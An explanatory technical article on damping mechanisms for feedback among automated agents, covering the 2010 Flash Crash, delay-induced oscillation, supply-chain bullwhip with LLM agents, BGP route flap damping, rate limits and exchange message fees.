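# Damping mechanisms for automated agent interactions

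## Feedback between automated agents and how it can be damped

A damping mechanism, or damper, is a rule that slows, caps, staggers or interrupts the reactions of automated agents so that disturbances shrink instead of grow. The agents can be trading programs, network routers, power grid controllers, or LLM agents, in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Each agent reacts to conditions that other agents help create. When the agents' actions change what those same agents react to next, they form a feedback loop. For example, a trading program may sell when a price falls, and its sale pushes the price down further. Many feedback loops are harmless, but some turn a small disturbance into a crash, a flood of messages or an oscillation before anyone has time to step in.

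Some of the best-documented cases come from financial markets because exchanges time-stamp every trade. The US Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is especially useful because a five-second damper took effect partway through.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices had been sliding all day amid worries about Greek government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. New York time, they fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, to lows 9 to 10% below the day's opening, then recovered most of that sudden drop in under half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) starts the sequence at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, set out to sell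 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, worth $50 times the index.

The company used an algorithm to do the selling. The algorithm sent sell orders to the market at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no instructions about price or how long to take. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, ranked by price and then by time of arrival.

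Some of the first buyers were market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell throughout the day, hold little for long, and profit from the small gap between their buying and selling prices. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential account-level records to sort more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour. They found 16 very active intermediaries, which they called high-frequency traders, and roughly 190 slower market makers. On the four days they studied, the high-frequency group as a whole never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Longer-term investors did not buy the rest. During the fall, the sellers among them sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. Arbitrageurs took up much of the difference, buying E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index,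 and so spread the fall to the stock market.

High-frequency traders then began to sell, aggressively unloading about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. They also traded heavily among themselves. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the CFTC and SEC. All of these trades counted toward the volume that set the algorithm's pace. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary published the day after the official report, identified the central feature of the event as a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume made the algorithm sell faster.

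By then, volatility (how widely a price varies over a given period) was far above its level of the previous three days, and liquidity (how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price far) had almost disappeared. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

At that second the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading through Stop Logic, a form of circuit breaker. Circuit breakers are automatic pauses that start when a price or index crosses a set threshold. Stop Logic is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions that become live sell orders once the price drops to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini more than 6 index points (about 0.6% at that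 day's prices), the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change and cancel them. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets a single restarting price.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m., and the price steadied and soon climbed. The CFTC and SEC reported that the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08, while Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) put the full recovery at 2:55.

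Individual shares fared worse than the futures. An account from CME Group, the futures exchange, shows Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture still falling after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in each of the three at different times, between 24 seconds and about five minutes after the futures pause, and orders went instead to venues that may have had even fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:49 p.m., three minutes after trading near $40. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

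### What remains in dispute

Waddell & Reed denied the role that others attributed to it. In a statement carried in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that the E-mini had rallied during its trade and that the gap between buying and selling prices had widened for less than a second. The sales figures give this some support. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause and still had some 40,000 to sell when the market began to rise, so heavy selling alone evidently did not determine the direction of the price. But the same sale does far more damage when the order book is empty than when it is full, so the company's observation does not show that its earlier selling was harmless.

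In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, had also contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel, in his case sell orders. Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim on the full order book at millisecond detail. They found that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but far from the current price, where imbalances had almost no relation to later price moves. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the data consistent with the regulators' earlier explanation of a large order in an unsettled market.

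Other researchers look to the links between markets. The abstract of Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* reports "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between venues broke down, leaving the large seller with only the buyers in its own market. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), Yueshen wrote that this cost the seller $98.6 million to $229.8 million, but described the true cause as not understood. Madhavan's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) also found that the splitting of trade across venues helps explain the most extreme price moves.

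The disagreement over the fast traders' role is probably the most instructive one for anyone designing a damper. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it "by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the published version, they stress a narrower statistical result, that the relation between these traders' holdings and price changes was much the same during the fall as on the three preceding days, while the relation for slower market makers changed. So agents can take part in a crash without departing from their normal behaviour, and testing each one alone on a calm day would have shown nothing odd.

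In slides prepared for a joint meeting that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) state that the rebound began with Stop Logic, a five-second pause in trading, and the timing fits to the second. Aldrich and colleagues point to a rival explanation. Reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. When the lag reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted their data may have come back once they knew which prices were stale. Aldrich and colleagues call this hypothesis preliminary and leave open the possibility that the pause was necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. It is reasonable to think that the pause helped, but with one crash and no comparison case, it is hard to say how much.

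### Gain, and the sum behind a cascade

Reinforcing feedback pushes in the same direction as the change that triggered it, as when a fall in price causes selling. Correcting feedback pushes the other way, as when a fall in price attracts bargain hunters. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms don't mean good and bad. A loop's behaviour depends largely on its gain and delay. Gain is the size of the next reaction divided by the size of the change that caused it. Delay is the time between the two, and too much of it can make even a correcting loop swing back and forth.

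Suppose that bad news takes 2% off a price, and that each fall causes enough selling to produce another fall 0.6 times as large. The gain is 0.6. The falls run 2%, 1.2%, 0.72%, 0.43% and so on, and their total approaches

2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5%.

The total change equals the first change divided by one minus the gain, for any gain between −1 and 1. A negative gain means the feedback is corrective.

| Gain | First four movements (%) | Total fall |
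|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 2, −1.2, 0.72, −0.43 | 1.25% |
| 0.3 | 2, 0.6, 0.18, 0.05 | about 2.9% |
| 0.6 | 2, 1.2, 0.72, 0.43 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 | 20% |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no limit |

Halving the gain from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the total from 5% to about 2.9%. Lowering the gain by 0.1 has a much larger effect when the gain is close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from 20% to 10%, while going from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it by less than half a percentage point. At a gain of 1 or more, the series has no limit, and the fall continues until something outside the sum stops it, such as sellers running out of things to sell.

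The sum also applies to the 9% rule, with contracts in place of percentages. If the algorithm's own sales count toward the volume it measures, a sale of 100 contracts leads to 9 more in the next minute, then to 0.81, for a total of about 110, so the algorithm alone is nearly harmless. But if fast traders pass each contract it sells around ten more times within the minute, the 100 contracts become 1,100 of volume. The algorithm then sells 9% of that, or 99 contracts, which makes the gain 0.99 and the total 10,000 contracts. Ten is an invented figure, and real volume does not respond so neatly. Still, the example shows why nobody could have identified the danger from the algorithm's settings, because most of the gain came from what the other traders did.

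The model does not include time, so it treats a four-minute fall the same as a four-day one and cannot show the swings that delay produces. It also has no thresholds. Real agents often do nothing until a price reaches some level and then act all at once, as with stop orders. Borrowed money has the same effect. Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own funds, and margin is the deposit that a broker or exchange requires against it. A trader who deposits $5,000 against an E-mini contract worth $50,000 has a leverage of ten, so a 5% fall costs $2,500, half the deposit. If the broker asks for more margin and the trader cannot pay, the broker sells the contract, which pushes the price down further.

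The model's most serious omission is probably changing liquidity, because it treats the gain as constant. As buyers leave, the same sale moves the price further and the gain rises. On 6 May, a sale of 1,000 contracts would have used up about 1% of the buy orders in the morning and nearly all of them at 2:45:28. A loop that looks safe with a gain of 0.6 on ordinary data may therefore have a higher gain during a sell-off.

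### Five things a damper can change

A damper can reduce the number of actions. For example, a rate limit might let an agent send at most ten messages a minute, however many it receives. A damper can also change the timing of actions, as a speed bump does when a trading venue holds every incoming order for a fraction of a second, or their size, as a position limit does by capping how many contracts one participant may hold. It can stop actions entirely, as a circuit breaker does when it halts trading. Finally, it can make the agents less alike. For instance, the operator of a group of trading programs might give them different selling thresholds so that one price does not trigger them all.

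Fewer or smaller reactions lower the gain, while a halt interrupts the series of reactions. After two rounds of the 0.6 example, the fall stands at 3.2%, with another 1.8 points still to come. If agents resume after the halt with the same intended trades and the order book is still thin, the halt only delays those 1.8 points. A pause has a lasting benefit when conditions change during it, and the CFTC and SEC reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds of Stop Logic. Similarity between agents matters because their reactions add up. If a hundred equal agents all sell into a fall and together produce a gain of 0.6, turning twenty of them into equally strong buyers reduces the net gain to 0.36, and the 2% shock leads to a total fall of about 3.1%.

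### What the designer has to settle

The design of any damper must specify what it measures, what triggers it, who applies it and how it ends. Stop Logic measured the price at which waiting orders in one contract would trade. It could instead have measured the number of buy orders left in the book, which had collapsed before the pause began. Its trigger was a move of 6 index points. A smaller threshold would have interrupted more ordinary trading, while a larger one would have let the price fall further before the pause.

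The exchange applied the rule inside its own matching system, so it did not need traders' consent. It had no authority over other venues, where the shares behind the index kept falling. The pause lasted a fixed five seconds and was followed by an auction. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well on the day but might be too short if major news broke. Traders would then have to work out a new price as well as check an old one, and the pause could end before they had finished.

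## Checking whether a delay will calm the system or make it oscillate

Delay usually helps with reinforcing loops like the one Stop Logic interrupted. Suppose a disturbance grows at a rate of half its current size per minute. With instant reactions, it doubles every 1.4 minutes. If every reaction comes one minute late, it doubles about every 2 minutes, and with a four-minute delay, about every 3.3. The disturbance still grows, so the delay only gives something else time to stop it. Where the gain is below 1, as in the earlier example of 0.6, the fall still adds up to 5% but takes longer.

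Delay affects correcting loops differently from reinforcing ones, because a correction can arrive after it is needed. Bargain hunters who react to a fall that ended some time ago may push the price up when it is already high. A rule that holds up every order on an exchange delays both kinds of loop.

### What "slowing down" can mean

"Slowing down" an agent can mean three changes with quite different effects. The agent may act later but check the current state just before it acts. It may act on old information, because its data arrive late or its actions take time to have any effect. Or it may take smaller steps, for example by correcting a tenth of an error at a time instead of half.

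Traders who replaced their orders during the Stop Logic pause acted later, but on fresh information, while those who relied on the late SPY price reports acted on old information. With an exchange speed bump, the information behind an order is also older by the time the order reaches the market, because the trader chooses it before the delay.

Most of the oscillation in a correcting loop comes from acting on old information. Smaller corrections limit the oscillation, but they also slow the agent's response to a real problem.

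### The delay equation

Consider a program that starts and stops servers to keep capacity at a target. Let x(t) be the shortage of servers at time t, and let k be the share of the shortage that the program corrects per minute. At k = 0.5 and a shortage of 100, it starts servers at a rate of 50 a minute and eases off as the gap closes. Now add a delay of T minutes between the shortage and the response to it:

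x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

The left side is the rate at which the shortage is changing now. The right side depends on the shortage T minutes ago, so the program keeps starting servers for T minutes after the shortage ends.

The shortage settles smoothly if kT is below 1/e (about 0.37), oscillates before settling if kT is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), and oscillates ever more widely if kT is above π/2. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives both limits with elementary mathematics. Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) gives λ = −k e^(−λT), and the shortage can settle smoothly only if λ is a real number. Writing y for λT turns the equation into y e^y = −kT. For real y, the smallest value of y e^y is −1/e, at y = −1, so no smooth solution exists when kT exceeds 1/e.

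At the upper limit, kT = π/2, the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late and keeps the wave going at constant size. This happens because the slope of a steady wave is always proportional to minus its height a quarter of a cycle earlier. The full cycle therefore lasts four times the delay, a result that *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also gives.

The table shows what happens at k = 0.5 per minute if the shortage has stayed at 100 servers for at least as long as the delay.

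| Delay | kT | What becomes of the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Half a minute | 0.25 | Closes smoothly |
| One minute | 0.5 | Turns into a surplus of about 4, then settles |
| Four minutes | 2 | Turns into a surplus of 150 by minute 6, a shortage of about 208 just before minute 14, and wider swings after that |

With this k, the system settles smoothly with delays up to about 44 seconds and remains stable up to about 3 minutes 8 seconds. But a stable system can settle so slowly that it is nearly useless. At a delay of three minutes, each cycle takes about 12 minutes and swings 88% as far as the one before, so the program would need over an hour to halve the disturbance.

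Real delays vary. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that if the loop is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable with any spread of delays that has the same average. A designer who knows only the average can therefore use it in the stability test and err on the safe side. The equation assumes that reactions are proportional to the gap and that k stays constant. Real systems also have limits, such as the number of available servers, that eventually stop the swings from widening.

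### Order swings in supply chains

Supply chains have suffered from delayed correction for decades. A shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory, and every delivery takes time. The bullwhip effect, which Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described in 1997, is the growth of order swings from each stage to the next one up. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main drivers the 1997 work identified: demand signal processing (firms mistake a busy week for a trend), order batching (they save up their orders), price fluctuations (they stock up when prices dip) and rationing (they ask for more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration).

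Batching can introduce swings even though it looks like a damper. A shop that sells 100 units every week but orders once every four weeks sends its supplier orders of 400, 0, 0 and 0. This cuts the number of messages by three quarters, but the supplier now sees steady demand as a series of spikes.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much forecasting and delivery times add. Their shop averages its sales over the last p periods and aims for enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover the lead time L between order and delivery. If sales in one period do not depend on sales in the last, the variance of its orders (the average squared distance from their mean) is at least

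1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of its sales. Take L = 2 weeks and p = 5. A week with 10 extra sales raises the five-week average by 2 and the stock target by 4. The shop orders 14 extra units, 10 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average and the order falls by 4. Each sale thus enters the orders twice, with weights of 1.4 and −0.4, and 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. Doubling the lead time to four weeks raises the figure to 3.88. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would bring it back down to 1.48, because each week's sales then move the target less. This is a case of acting in smaller steps, and its price is that the shop takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand.

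### The beer game, with people and with LLM agents

The formula describes a shop that follows its rule exactly. The classic evidence on how people order comes from the beer game, which Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) used as an experiment. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they decide only how much to order from the next stage up. They cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks. The team tries to keep the total cost of spare stock and unfilled orders low.

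Sterman found that the results departed systematically from the best possible play. A simple rule, in which players started from an anchor and adjusted it, explained their orders well. He attributed the poor results to "misperceptions of feedback". Long and colleagues describe a typical mistake, forgetting beer that is on order but has not arrived. A player who is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra each week until the first delivery arrives three weeks later will have ordered 30 cases to fill a gap of 10. In the delay equation, k is then 1 per week and T is 3 weeks, so kT is 3, nearly twice the stability limit. This figure is rough because the equation treats weekly orders as a continuous flow. A player who counted the beer on order would order the 10 cases only once, which would eliminate the overshoot without changing delivery times.

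Long and colleagues replaced all four players with LLM agents. They ran 25-week games 30 times for each of their main models and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech cohorts. On average, agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower. But costs varied widely between runs. GPT-5 mini had a mean cost of 3,927 but a worst run of 8,644, and its standard deviation was 45% of the mean, compared with 26% for Qwen-3 4B.

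Customer demand was identical in every run, so this spread came from the agents. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed a lot, and the differences grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 sampled answers did not reduce it. They attribute this to the models having no stable ordering policy and repeating systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting stock already on the way, much as people do.

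Two simple measures cut costs without faster deliveries. A fixed budget that capped how much an agent could order cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Showing every agent the current week's customer demand cut them by 18%, 25% and 7% respectively. For the more advanced models, a five-week history with an analysis of volatility did worse than the current figure alone. The budget limited the size of the agents' steps, and the demand figure gave them fresher information. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may order more steadily.

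*EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tasks for LLM agents, uses a different version of the game, in which one LLM agent plays alongside three stages that follow fixed equations. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2. This isolates one agent's ordering, but it cannot show several LLM agents amplifying one another's errors.

### Route flap damping

Internet routing has the longest record of a damper that did harm before engineers repaired it. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach and by what path. A route flaps when it repeatedly disappears and returns. According to RIPE, a forum of network operators, processing these changes in the early 1990s could overload routers and make them crash in cycles. Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to break this cycle.

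Under the rule, a router keeps a penalty score for each route it learns from each neighbour. With Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points and a change of path adds 500. The score halves every 15 minutes. If it rises above 2,000, the router stops using the route until the score drops below 750, or for an hour at most. Three withdrawals two minutes apart bring the score to about 2,740 and put the route out of use for 28 minutes.

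*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that the rule could also suppress a sound route for up to an hour after it had gone down and come back once. When a router loses a path, it tries alternatives through neighbours that have not yet processed the loss, and it announces each new choice. In the paper's example of five fully connected routers, a single withdrawal reaches an outside router as three changes of path and one withdrawal. The outside router counts each of these as a separate fault, and the total of nearly 2,500 points takes about 26 minutes to decay to 750, whether or not the original link has recovered.

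Shortening a second timer in the same routers made routes slower to recover. After announcing a route, a router waits 30 seconds before announcing another change to it, and then sends only its latest choice. When Mao and colleagues cut this wait to 5 seconds in a simulation of a real part of the internet, the average time for a returning route to become usable rose from 243 to 558 seconds, because more of the intermediate changes got through and added to the penalty. With damping switched off, the time was 1.7 seconds. A router uses current information when the 30-second wait ends, but the penalty makes it keep acting on past changes.

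Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that route flap damping works as intended when a route flaps persistently, but lengthens recovery when the route flaps only a few times. By 2006 RIPE was advising operators to turn damping off.

The fix was to raise the suppression threshold. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) used a week of measurements in which 3% of prefixes produced 36% of the messages. A threshold of 2,000 cut routing messages by 47% but suppressed 13% of prefixes. Raising it to 6,000 suppressed only 1.3% of prefixes and still cut messages by 19%. At 12,000, the rule suppressed 0.2% of prefixes and cut messages by 11%. The paper recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations* (Mosig, Bush and colleagues) found that this advice still held on data from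 2020, although the volume of route changes had grown about tenfold.

Operators seem to have been slow to follow it. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) estimated that at least 9% of the networks measured used damping, most of them with the old vendor defaults. In 2014, Pelsser and colleagues had advised vendors to keep those defaults to avoid disrupting existing setups. APNIC's *Should you update your Route Flap Damping parameters?* (2021), a post by one of the researchers behind the 2020 data, urged Cisco and Juniper to change them.

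### A test to run before adding delay

A designer can check a proposed delay in four steps.

1. Follow one disturbance around the loop. If the agents' reaction enlarges it, delay will slow the growth. If the reaction shrinks it, continue with the next steps.
2. Add up T: the age of the data, the time to decide, the proposed delay and the time before an action takes effect.
3. Measure k for all the agents together. Remove 10 servers, say, and wait for the response to begin. If the agents start adding servers at a rate of 5 a minute, k is 0.5.
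4. Multiply k by T and compare the result with 0.37 and 1.57. Leave a wide margin, since agents may react more strongly in a crisis than in a test.

Step 3 has to cover the whole group. Suppose ten agents manage the same servers, each correcting 5% of any shortage per minute, and a server takes one minute to start. Each agent alone has a kT of 0.05, but together they have a kT of 0.5, which produces an overshoot of about 4%. If the operator responds to the overshoot by adding a three-minute approval hold to every request, T rises to four minutes and kT to 2, which produces the widening swings in the last row of the table.

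The operator could keep the hold if the agents checked again when it ended and counted the servers already starting. Otherwise, the agents would have to take smaller steps. With a four-minute delay, the group's k must stay below 0.39 for the system to settle at all and below about 0.09 for it to settle smoothly, so each agent would correct less than 1% of the shortage per minute. The operator could also search the logs for swings. A cycle about four times as long as the total delay suggests that the loop is already close to its stability limit.

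The equation will not reveal whether a rule misreads its input, as route flap damping did. To check for that, Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode called "Calculate But Do Not Damp", in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing anything. Operators can test a rule for agents the same way, by running it on live traffic without delaying any actions and counting how many properly working agents it would have delayed.

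## Limiting the number of messages: quotas, order-to-trade ratios, fees and taxes

Route flap damping counted routing messages and wrongly treated some of them as faults. Many other dampers also count messages, because an operator can do that without understanding what the messages mean. An operator can reduce the number of messages with a quota, which limits how many an agent may send, or with a fee, which sets a price per message and lets the agent decide how many to send.

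Suppose an exchange can process a million messages a minute and has 100 members. A quota of 10,000 messages a minute for each member guarantees that the total stays within the exchange's capacity. But a member that has used up its quota on trivial updates cannot cancel a dangerous order, even if other members have unused quota. If the exchange instead charges a fee for each message, that member can pay to cancel the order, but the total may exceed the exchange's capacity. The fee also has the least effect in a crash, when a few cents are trivial compared with the loss that a message might prevent.

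Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare message fees to road pricing. Each trader's messages impose computing costs on everyone who uses the exchange, just as each driver slows the others at rush hour. The fee is meant to change behaviour, so it may be working well even if it collects almost no money. An operator can also combine a fee for ordinary days with a quota high enough to matter only in an emergency.

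### Token buckets

The token bucket is the usual rate limiter in computing. Each agent has a store of tokens, uses one per message, and receives new tokens at a steady rate until the store is full. An agent that receives 10 tokens a minute and can store 30 can send at most 30 + 5 × 10 = 80 messages in five minutes.

If each message uses one token, an agent whose token bucket holds 30 tokens and refills at 10 per minute can send 30 messages within a second. The refill rate sets the long-run average, while the bucket's capacity sets the largest burst, which often matters more in a cascade. After a quiet hour, every bucket is full. If one event then sets off 1,000 agents, they can send 30,000 messages at once, three times what their refill rate allows per minute. Cutting the capacity to 5 tokens would reduce the burst to 5,000 messages without changing the average. A token bucket also leaves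 the gain of a feedback loop unchanged until the tokens run out.

The designer has to decide what happens to messages beyond the limit. If the system holds them until new tokens arrive and an agent writes 80 messages at once, the last one leaves five minutes later, carrying old information. As the delay equation showed, this delay can make a correcting loop oscillate. If the system rejects the extra messages instead, the agent can look again and decide whether they are still worth sending.

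A limit on each agent does not limit the total if agents can multiply. Suppose that every minute each agent starts one copy of itself, and every copy gets its own full bucket. One agent becomes 16 after four minutes. By the end of the fifth minute, the group can have sent 790 messages instead of 80, with no agent over its limit. To prevent this, the operator can make an agent share one bucket with everything it starts, or give one bucket to each owner. The same choice arises on platforms for AI agents. With a shared bucket, though, one runaway agent can use up the tokens that the others need, so the operator can limit each agent as well as the group.

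### The order-to-trade ratio

Stock exchanges often limit the order-to-trade ratio, the number of order messages a trader sends for each resulting trade. Unlike a plain quota, a ratio lets a firm send more messages if it trades more, so it doesn't penalise a large firm for being busy.

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since 2018 and requires trading venues to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. The detailed rules divide messages by trades and subtract one. A trader who sends 5,000 messages and makes 100 trades has a ratio of

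5,000 / 100 − 1 = 49.

Subtracting one from the order-to-trade ratio removes the orders that traded, so a trader whose every order trades has a ratio of zero. Other exchanges usually skip the subtraction and would report a ratio of 49 as 50:1.

A high ratio can be a sign of abuse, such as spoofing or quote stuffing, in which a trader floods an exchange with messages to slow down competitors. It can also come from ordinary market making. A firm that offers to buy a share at 99.90 and sell it at 100.10 has to move both prices when news changes the share's value. If the value jumps to 100.50 and the firm is slow to react, a faster trader will buy at 100.10 and the firm will lose 0.40. Economists call this loss adverse selection.

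Suppose the firm replaces both prices ten times a minute. Over an eight-hour day it sends 9,600 messages, and if it makes 96 trades, its ratio under the EU formula is 99. If prices move twice as often the next day but the number of trades stays the same, the ratio rises to 199. The limit is therefore tightest on market makers when prices are volatile, which is when they are already inclined to withdraw. In the model in *High Frequency Market Making* (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, 2017), a fast market maker supplies less liquidity as volatility increases.

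Exemptions can protect these firms. The Oslo Stock Exchange, for instance, does not count orders that stand unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improve an order's price or size. The firm in the earlier example changes its prices every six seconds, so none of its messages would count. Orders that a trader posts and cancels within half a second would all count.

### How message fees affected traffic

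Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which researchers compare the traders or stocks affected by a new rule with unaffected ones, or with the period before the rule. Canada, Italy and Norway introduced message fees in 2012. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) studies the Canadian fee, and *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) studies the Italian one. India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) applied fees twice, first on its own initiative and later on its regulator's. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* (Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas) compares the two occasions.

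| Fee | Charge | Messages that count | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | About 0.022 cents per message, no threshold | All, with exemptions for registered market makers | The same 248 stocks in March and April 2012, with no unaffected group |
| Italy | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above 100 per trade, up to €1,000 per firm per day | All orders, added up daily | 51 Italian stocks and 51 similar ones from five other countries, two months before and after |
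| Oslo | 0.05 kroner per message above 70 per trade | Orders cancelled or made worse within a second, added up monthly | Stocks with high and low ratios, May and September 2012 |
| India, exchange's fee | A fee on high ratios in share derivatives | All orders from all traders | Stocks with futures and similar stocks without |
| India, regulator's fee | A fee on high ratios in share derivatives | Algorithmic orders more than 1% from the last price, market makers exempt | Stocks with futures and similar stocks without |

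In Canada, total messages fell by about 30% from March to April. Malinova and colleagues classed 94 of 3,516 trader accounts as message-intensive, and these sent 82% of all messages. On average, each made about 5,000 trades a day and sent 250,000 messages, which would cost only about $55 at 0.022 cents per message. Uncertainty probably contributed to the size of the response, because each firm's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent, and nobody knew the price in advance. Slower trading may also explain some of the decline, since the value of trading per stock fell by about a quarter. A later study of the same fee, *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), estimated that high-frequency traders' messages fell by about 20%.

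Italy's fee was also small compared with its effect. A firm with 200,000 orders and 1,000 trades in a day would reach the €1,000 cap, and any further messages would cost it nothing. Yet Friederich and Payne cite a study by the Italian regulator showing that the market's average daily order-to-trade ratio, which had ranged from 30 to 200, dropped to 10 or less. They suspect the few firms concerned feared tougher measures if they did not comply.

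The response in Oslo is less clear. Jørgensen and colleagues found 64 cases in which an exchange member's ratio in a particular stock exceeded 50 in May. By September these ratios had fallen by 36% on average. Some would have fallen anyway, because an extreme month is often followed by a more ordinary one. When the researchers compared whole stocks, the ratio fell by about 11 more in the high-ratio group, but this difference could have been due to chance.

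India's exchange introduced its fee to relieve overloaded computers, and the order-to-trade ratio fell in single-stock futures (contracts to buy or sell a share at a later date). But the ratio rose in the ordinary share market, where the fee did not apply. The regulator's fee had no effect on the overall ratio. Traders moved their orders to within 1% of the last price, where orders were exempt.

### Effects on the cost of trading

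Fewer messages don't benefit investors if trading becomes more expensive. In Canada, the spread between the best buying and selling prices, one measure of trading cost, widened by 9% in the first month of the fee. Malinova and colleagues attribute this to market makers, who updated their prices less often and wanted more compensation for the risk of trading at an outdated price. The message-intensive accounts had been supplying liquidity in around 48% of all transactions.

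Institutions paid wider spreads, but there was no significant increase for small investors who traded immediately against a waiting order. Small investors did lose more on their own waiting orders. Jørgensen and colleagues, citing a later version of the Canadian paper, report that costs for small investors rose too.

In Italy the spread did not change significantly, but the order book became thinner. The quantity available at the best prices fell by about 20%, and the quantity across the five best price levels fell by about 30%. The price impact of trading, measured as the price change from one trade before to ten trades after, rose by about 45%. Depth also fell when Friederich and Payne included other electronic venues, so trading elsewhere did not make up for the loss. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the Italian study as finding a 15% increase in spreads, but the published version does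 not report that increase.

The rise in price impact is the most worrying result for cascades. If each sale moves the price 45% further and traders react to falls as before, a loop with a gain of 0.6 now has a gain of 0.87. The 2% shock from the earlier example then causes a total fall of about 15% instead of 5%. Real traders would not react so mechanically, but the example shows how a rule that cuts message traffic could make a price cascade worse.

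The fee may not have caused these changes. Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, looked at Italy from 2011 to 2013 and found no meaningful impact on liquidity or volatility. The matched foreign stocks strengthen Friederich and Payne's study, but the euro debt crisis was also worsening in the spring of 2012, and it hit Italy harder than most of the comparison countries.

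Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant change in Oslo's spreads or depth, but their estimates are imprecise. The high-ratio stocks had an average spread of about 2%, and the margin of error on the change in spread was more than 0.2 percentage points, so they could have missed a widening as large as Canada's.

The Indian exchange's own fee improved liquidity, while the regulator's fee had little effect on it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adverse selection costs for liquidity suppliers fell by about 1.8 percentage points under the exchange's fee. They argue that unproductive orders had been clogging the queue and making it harder for suppliers to update their prices in time.

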